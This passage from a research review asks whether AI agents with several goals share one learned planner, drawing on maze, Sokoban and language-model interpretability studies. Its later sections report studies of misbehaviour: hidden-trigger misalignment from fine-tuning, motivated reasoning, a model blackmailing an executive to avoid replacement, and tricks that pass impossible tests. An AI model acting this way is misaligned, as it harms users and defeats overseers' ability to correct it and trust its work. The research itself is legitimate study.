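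The networks reused dynamical motifs, Driscoll and colleagues' term for recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one computation. For example, a network's activity could settle at any point on a ring, and that point stored the remembered direction. Several tasks that needed this kind of memory used the same ring. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

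Driscoll and colleagues then trained networks on every task except the one that combines the delay with the opposite response. They taught the networks this task by adjusting only the rule input, not the connections between units. The networks learned it by combining motifs they already had. Networks that had practised only two other tasks, one requiring memory and one requiring the opposite response, learned it about as quickly. Without practice at the opposite response, learning was slower and more variable.

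Changing the rule input makes the same network do a different task well, so the network passes the input test and a version of the redirection test. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster of units, the network got worse only at tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another cluster mainly affected tasks that required the opposite response. The tasks share a set of components, and each task uses some of them.

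None of this involves a planner, because each trial calls for a single response. But if planning is also made up of smaller tools, two motives could share some of those tools and not others. For instance, a craving and a concern for health might use the same memory for routes but different ways of comparing them.

The sharing may also be weaker when tasks demand more memory. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. Four kinds produced largely overlapping activity, and after training, the networks hardly needed the cue that distinguished these four. The fifth, a sequential task that required working memory, produced almost separate activity and still needed its cue. Planning several steps ahead also relies on working memory, so results from simple choices may not generalise to it.

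Monkeys show similar sharing. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to look at a coloured shape and then move their eyes to one of four targets. In the first task, the shape determined whether the correct target was at the upper left or the lower right, and in the second, the colour did. In the third, the colour determined whether it was at the upper right or the lower left. The task changed once a monkey was doing well, and the monkey had to discover the new one from its rewards.

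The experimenters trained a classifier to read the colour from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during one of the colour tasks. The classifier also worked on activity from the other colour task, although the two tasks required different eye movements. A classifier for the direction of the response worked across the two tasks that used the same pair of targets. Other brain regions represented colour more separately for each task.

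Activity before the picture appeared also carried information about which task the monkey believed it was doing. As a monkey discovered that colour now mattered instead of shape, the shared representation of colour grew stronger and that of shape grew weaker. This belief persisted even when the input didn't indicate it. While the monkeys did the third task, a classifier could tell which of the other two they had done before it with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

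The monkeys therefore fail the input test. The same red shape could lead to different eye movements, depending on what had earned them juice in recent trials. Recordings alone cannot show whether disrupting the shared activity would impair every task that uses it. A more basic limitation is that the monkeys worked for juice in all three tasks, so only the rule for getting it changed and not their motive.

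### The cheese and the corner

One maze-solving network has two goals in a stronger sense. In training, it was rewarded for reaching cheese that was always within the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated what determined which it did. Turner, who helped start shard theory, supervised the research.

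Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. A prediction from three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps along the path. It would not matter to an agent that weighed only the length of each route. The cheese goal seems to become active when cheese looks close, as shard theory would predict.

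About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of values that roughly correspond to places in the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

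They could also redirect the network by hand. Raising just one of 32,768 values, in one of the cheese channels, often sent the network past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. On small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step on the direct route to a chosen square was about 0.65 after an edit to one channel and 0.70 after edits to all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner.

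The maze network therefore partly passes the redirection test. It also passes the input test, because it computes each move from the current picture of the maze. But it offers only weak evidence of a shared planner. The edits changed the information about where the cheese was, and a network with separate route-finders for the cheese and the corner would respond the same way. To test for sharing, an experimenter would have to find the part that works out routes, damage it, and see whether the network got worse at reaching both places.

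It is also unclear whether the network plans at all. It finds its way through mazes it has never seen, which looks like planning, but Mini and colleagues studied how it represents its goals, not whether it works out a route in advance.

The network's two goals also don't behave like weights in a sum. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the activity associated with the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. Mini and colleagues got both effects at once by subtracting the cheese activity and adding the corner activity, so the two signals seem to be at least partly independent.

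### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence of a learned planner comes from networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a separate model of what its moves would do.

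Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read two predictions about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the network's plan. Parts of the plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that did. When the experimenters made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

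To check that the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that the plan followed the long one. When they changed where the network planned for the player to walk, it solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which of its three layers they altered. When they changed where it planned for a box to go, it did so in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of attempts.

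In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network with the same design. This network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, many of which correspond to a single direction of movement. If a square is active in a "right" channel for boxes, the network will push a box to the right from that square. Connections between the channels extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

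In something close to a damage test, Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network could use them only for what it saw at that moment. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so their larger number was not the main reason for the difference.

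Damage to the planner therefore harms foresight, but this network has only one goal, getting every box onto a target. The network that Bush and colleagues steered has the same goal. They changed its route, and counted a change as successful only if the network still solved the level. One planner does handle several subgoals within this goal, since the path channels serve several boxes at once, and some of them hold a later box's route until an earlier box has moved out of the way.

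In Sokoban, the player loses 0.1 points with each step, so shorter routes score higher. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not reflect route length. The network tends to choose short routes because paths grow a few squares at a time, and a short path usually connects a box to its target first. This tendency comes from how the planner works, not from how the network represents the goal. If the network used the same planner for a second goal, it would presumably tend to choose short routes there too, even if time did not matter for that goal.

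A plan also takes time to form. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that it sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The smaller network's plans were less complete at first but caught up over the next few moves. If such a network had several goals, this delay would add to the advantage that a longer-lasting goal has in the two-state example.

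### A puzzle with two colours

None of these systems combines a planner that emerged from training with more than one goal.

| | More than one goal | Planner | Redirection | Damage | Input alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor-feature agents | Yes | Built in | Passes for goals like practised ones | Would harm every goal, by design | In some experiments |
| Networks with 15 tasks | Several tasks | No | Passes, but without planning | Harms only tasks that use the damaged part | Yes |
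| Monkeys | Several tasks, one reward | Not tested | Behaviour follows the believed task | Recordings cannot show this | No |
| Maze network | Two | Not shown | Passes in part | Does not separate shared from separate route-finding | Yes |
| Sokoban networks | One | Yes | Changes the route, not the goal | Harms planning for the one goal | Does not apply |

An experimenter could fill the gap with a version of Sokoban that has red and blue boxes and a cue showing which colour currently earns a reward. If the cue changed halfway through a level, probes should show the network replacing its plan with one for the other colour, and it should carry out the new plan equally well. Erasing the path channels should then make the network worse at long puzzles for both colours but still able to make a single obvious push. Mazes might work too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement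 Learning* (2026), agents learn to reach an object such as a red cross, and the maze sometimes contains a second object that earns nothing. Rewarding the second object whenever a cue was present would make it a second goal.

The network might develop a separate planner for each colour. The language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) similarly acquired planning abilities piecemeal rather than a single mechanism for every task. If the network has separate planners, damaging some part of it should make it worse with red boxes but not with blue ones.

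Sokoban could also distinguish capture from pooling. Suppose the current goal involves only the red boxes, and the shortest route for one of them traps a blue box in a corner. Another route is four steps longer but leaves the blue box free. A captured planner would take the shorter route, while a pooling planner might take the longer one.

The answer would depend on training. If only one colour ever mattered in each level, training would not reward the network for protecting the other. Suppose instead that the cue switches to blue later in 20 per cent of levels, and that the network then loses 5 points if a blue box is trapped. Trapping the box would lose 1 point on average, while the detour loses 0.4, so training should favour the detour. If the cue switched in fewer than 8 per cent of levels, training should favour the short route. Pooling may therefore develop when an agent's goals often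 change while the effects of its earlier plans still matter.

The most direct way to test the objection would be to train the network on long puzzles for blue boxes but only one-push puzzles for red, then give it a red puzzle that needs twenty moves. If it solved this about as well as a blue one, it would be using a planner developed for one goal to pursue another that had never needed foresight. If it failed, it would probably have to learn foresight separately for each goal through practice, and it would get much more of that practice with far-sighted goals.

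## Language models: one set of abilities, many contexts

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Once training ends, its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) are the same for every prompt. Depending on the prompt, the same weights can write a sonnet, a tax letter or a computer program, and can write as a patient adviser or a swindler. Language models are therefore a natural place to look for capture, since their abilities stay fixed while the goal changes. But one set of weights can contain many separate mechanisms, so a model could still plan for different goals in different ways.

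### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but an experiment published in March 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that they can still plan ahead. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

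They then changed these patterns. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended its line with "a powerful habit". They could also insert the pattern for a word that didn't rhyme. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model would normally have written about the peaceful night, but when they inserted "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had an effect only at the line break.

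This is a small version of the redirection test. The researchers changed only the goal, and the model found a sensible way to reach the new one. However, both goals were words at the end of a line, and the plan was only a few words long. The researchers also found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Other researchers disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activity over first lines that ended in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference near the end of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words leading up to it. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism. But in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*,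 Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and it seemed to improvise. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the activity that promoted "habit" had no effect until the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it began a line with "digits" because it was about to sort them. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "sort", the model started a different program, which failed.

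Ma and Rui (2026) suggest an explanation for the disagreement in *Where's the Plan?*. In three families of models, they could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, more easily in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did, because these models still used information from the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues allowed changes at that word as well as at the line break, so some of their results may come from changing which word the model was rhyming with rather than from changing a plan.

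*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested an even shorter plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Suppressing the activity for "accountant" made "an" less likely. With couplets, even the 14-billion version did little planning. When the researchers pushed it towards a new rhyme, the words before the rhyme changed, but they led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

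Planning in these models is piecemeal, probably because some kinds of planning reduce errors in training more than others and a small model cannot learn them all. This is evidence against a single planner, at least in models of this size. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. If planning is piecemeal, a goal that a prompt has just activated can use only the kinds of planning the model learned in training. Larger models seem to plan more, but these experiments don't show whether different goals share more of that planning.

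### Dispositions that depend on the prompt

A planned rhyme is a very narrow goal. A disposition that affects many different choices is more like a human motive, and a little extra training can produce one by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

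Such a disposition can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in the format of a piece of code.

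This is context gating, and it bears on the claim that a motive fades if the agent avoids its trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Even after 10,000, models that behaved well on the standard questions could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. In Chan's toy model, the candy shard loses its influence while the person stays out of the shop. In the experiment, the misaligned disposition lost its influence over ordinary conversation but kept some in the context where it had formed. A far-sighted motive might similarly come to determine nearly all of an agent's decisions and still be overridden whenever the trigger appears.

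Harmless examples can even strengthen a hidden disposition. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

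They found a weaker version of the effect with misalignment. In the examples of the disposition, an assistant gamed the criterion for success, always after a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of questions when given that prompt again, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the examples were instead ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under the grading-script prompt but stayed at 4.5 per cent under the ordinary one.

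Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If every example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the examples alone can't show which of the two goes with German. Training then tends to attribute German to the lists, which are the more prominent feature, and this has no effect in a conversation without lists. Lists without the name or the German correct the mistake. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

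L = 1 / [1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)].

Here n is the number of examples that carry the trait, m is the number of clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble those with the trait, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and n = 5,000, L is 3 per cent if there are no clean examples and 76 per cent if there are 100,000 that closely match the others (q = 1). If the clean examples are unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 3 per cent however many there are.

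The formula fits the overall pattern of the results, but Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. It does not explain why one of their models, given enough of the other examples, learned the trait without any clean ones. Their language experiments also used two small models and data made for the experiments.

### Does ability survive the switch?

For capture, whether a model stays as capable as before matters more than whether a trigger changes its disposition. After training on the fish recipes, GPT-4o did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But the questions had nothing to do with fish, so the disposition was probably inactive during the test. The result shows that the training did little general damage, but it doesn't show how capable the model is when it sees the trigger. That would be easy to test directly, for example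 by giving a model that responds to "Michael" the same planning puzzles with and without the name.

Two studies of harmless triggers give indirect evidence. The developers of the Gaperon models trained them to switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that mattered most to the trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German. The two groups shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, which is far more than chance would produce.

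In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through one of these models and found less sharing in the middle layers, where the trigger's signal took a form that classifiers trained on ordinary French did not recognise. Only the last layer turned the signal into French words, and that layer handles ordinary French in the same way. The trigger therefore seems to have its own route to an ability the model also uses for other purposes. Capture of planning would look much like this, although a model can change languages without planning.

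### Reasoning towards a trained preference

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested whether this reasoning shifts to favour whatever training has rewarded. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. One copy was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. The others were each rewarded for recommending one type of option: the safe choice in a gamble, the risky choice, an immediate payment, or a larger payment later. Each copy went through 230 to 238 training problems ten times. Howe and Carroll then gave it about 60 new problems, along with written principles that asked for the opposite of what it had learned.

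As training went on, every copy followed the principles less and increasingly misread them or played them down in its reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, which would raise awareness and lead to social change. Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose in all five settings. As a check, one of the researchers also rated 50 responses from late in training. These ratings matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

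The payment problems are the most relevant to far-sighted motives. The copy trained to prefer immediate payments gave reasons to ignore principles that favoured waiting, and the copy trained to prefer later payments did the same with principles that favoured the present. Reasoning supported both preferences in the same way, as we would expect if it were not tied to either one.

The design limits what the experiment can show about planning. The trained preference was active on every problem, so nothing switched it on or off, and each answer was a single recommendation that required no sequence of steps. The main prompt asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll removed this request, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

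### Turning up desperation

Research on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions offers a closer parallel to a visceral state. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. To find the pattern for each emotion, they took the model's average activity for that emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. They could then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model worked on something else. These patterns represent the concept of an emotion and influence what the model does. The experiments don't address whether the model feels anything.

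The patterns affected which activities the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model had previously chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15 per cent with "hostile" strengthened.

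In another test, an earlier version of the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that a new system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without intervention, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of attempts. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, while weakening "desperate" or strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. Blackmail takes some planning, because the model has to notice that the affair gives it leverage, work out who can stop the replacement and write to him before the deadline.

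As Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the model's anger, blackmail first became more common and then less. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. The researchers think extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. If so, anger captures planning at moderate strength and weakens it at high strength, much as Loewenstein proposed for people. But the anger may instead have changed the model's goal from avoiding replacement to hurting the executive, since telling everyone serves the second goal better. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the angry model a task in which revenge also takes several steps.

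Programming tasks show skill more clearly. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. A model can report this, or it can find a trick that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. The rate of tricks rose from about 5 per cent when "desperate" was strongly suppressed to about 70 per cent when it was strongly boosted. One task was to add up long lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. With "desperate" moderately boosted, the model found that the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, and it used a formula for such lists after checking only ten entries. This took competent analysis of the tests, and the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

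This is probably the nearest thing to capture in a language model so far. A temporary internal change altered what the model worked towards, and the model seemed to use its skill for the new aim. But Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often the model cheated or blackmailed and did not measure how well it planned. A fair comparison of its planning under the original aim and the new one would need equally difficult tasks for each.

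### How long a triggered goal can last

The dominance side's best reply was that far-sighted motives stay active longer, so more of their long plans survive. Language models may weaken that reply. The emotion patterns in Sonnet 4.5 mostly track what is relevant to the text the model is about to write, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a state that persists by itself. But the model can look back at everything already in the conversation, including its own chain of thought. If a trigger leads it to write down a goal, it can still read that goal after the trigger has stopped having any direct effect.

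A person with a craving can write a note too, but people seldom do, and they can ignore it later. In the two-state example, a hot-state plan that needed five more periods survived 8 per cent of the time. Suppose a written goal revives the plan in three-quarters of the cases where it would otherwise lapse. The risk of lapsing then falls from 40 to 10 per cent a period, and the plan survives 59 per cent of the time, as often as one made in the cold state.

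Something like this revival may have happened in the programming tasks. In one conversation that Sofroniew and colleagues followed without intervening, activity for "desperate" rose as the model read that its code had failed again, and fell once a trick had passed the tests. Each failure stayed in the record, so the model could return to it.

But the written record also preserves the original instructions, which usually come first and describe what the user wants. Being written down helps a far-sighted goal as much as a short-sighted one. People can also read the record and step in, although they would be less likely to notice a trick if the reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

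Training should also favour one stable goal, which is to finish whatever the prompt has assigned. Developers commonly reward models for completing tasks, and a model that abandons a long task for some passing goal completes fewer of them. A model trained this way would persist until a task is done and then work just as hard on a different one. Its disposition to complete tasks would last, but the content of its goal would still depend on the context. If the model mistook a trigger for an assignment, it could pursue the resulting goal with all the persistence it had learned in training.

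In the forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant argues that shard theory describes present language models fairly well but may fail for later ones. The participant expects systems to grow more coherent as they become more intelligent and reflect more on themselves, until they in effect maximise one goal or a collection of goals that won a complex competition. This is close to the dominance argument and could be right, but the thread contains no experimental evidence for it, and the argument doesn't show that the goal with the longest horizon would win. The work on hidden triggers also suggests caution about judging when the competition is over, because a model can look coherent in every ordinary conversation and still behave quite differently when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a mention of fish.

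The dominance argument faces another difficulty here, because a model that only answers prompts cannot choose its prompts to avoid triggers. Its weights also stay fixed while people use it, so nothing it does in a conversation strengthens or weakens a disposition unless developers later train on that conversation. An agent that browses the web or keeps its own notes has more control over what it reads next, and could avoid a trigger if it predicted the effect. Without that control, a far-sighted disposition would have to become dominant during training.

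### Two goals in one model

None of these experiments triggers two goals in the same model and compares how well it plans for each. An experiment that did could use a simulated town with buses, shops and opening hours. The model would be rewarded for having as much money as possible at the end of the month when the prompt contains the name Alice, and for getting chocolate quickly when it contains Michael. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest tying each goal to its name by making the two sets of examples as alike as possible in every other respect. During training, Alice's tasks would need long plans, while Michael's would need only a single step because the shop next door would always be open.

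The experimenter would then close the shop next door, so that getting chocolate took ten steps, and compare the model's success at this task with its success at Alice's tasks, much as in the proposed Sokoban test. The model's earlier training would already have covered shops and buses, so the town would need unfamiliar rules. The experimenter would also train a second model only on Michael's one-step tasks, to measure how much of the success came from that earlier training.

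The three tests for a shared planner could follow.

- **Redirection:** keep Alice's name in the prompt but replace the internal pattern for her goal with the one for Michael's. The model should go for chocolate as skilfully as if it had read Michael's name.
- **Damage:** find the components that Alice's long plans depend on and switch them off. If the goals share a planner, long plans for chocolate should fail too, while a purchase next door should still succeed.
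- **Input:** let the model write some reasoning about chocolate, then remove Michael's name and leave the reasoning in place. In a second version, remove both. If the model carries on towards the chocolate only in the first version, the chain of thought is what keeps the goal active.

The same town could distinguish capture from pooling. Suppose one route to the chocolate takes ten minutes and costs a month's savings, and another takes eleven minutes and costs almost nothing. A planner fully captured by Michael's goal would take the first route. If the model took the second, and the model trained only for Michael did not, then Alice's goal would still affect the plan while inactive.

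Researchers could begin with a much smaller experiment. Ma and Rui traced most of the rhyme planning in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. In a strict version of their test, replacing those heads' contributions at the line break changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of attempts, nearly as often as replacing all the activity there. Researchers could switch off the same five heads and see whether the model also gets worse at choosing "an" before "accountant", or at planning the next step of a program. If only rhyming got worse, those heads would belong to a specialised planner, and a newly triggered goal could use them only if it needed a rhyme.
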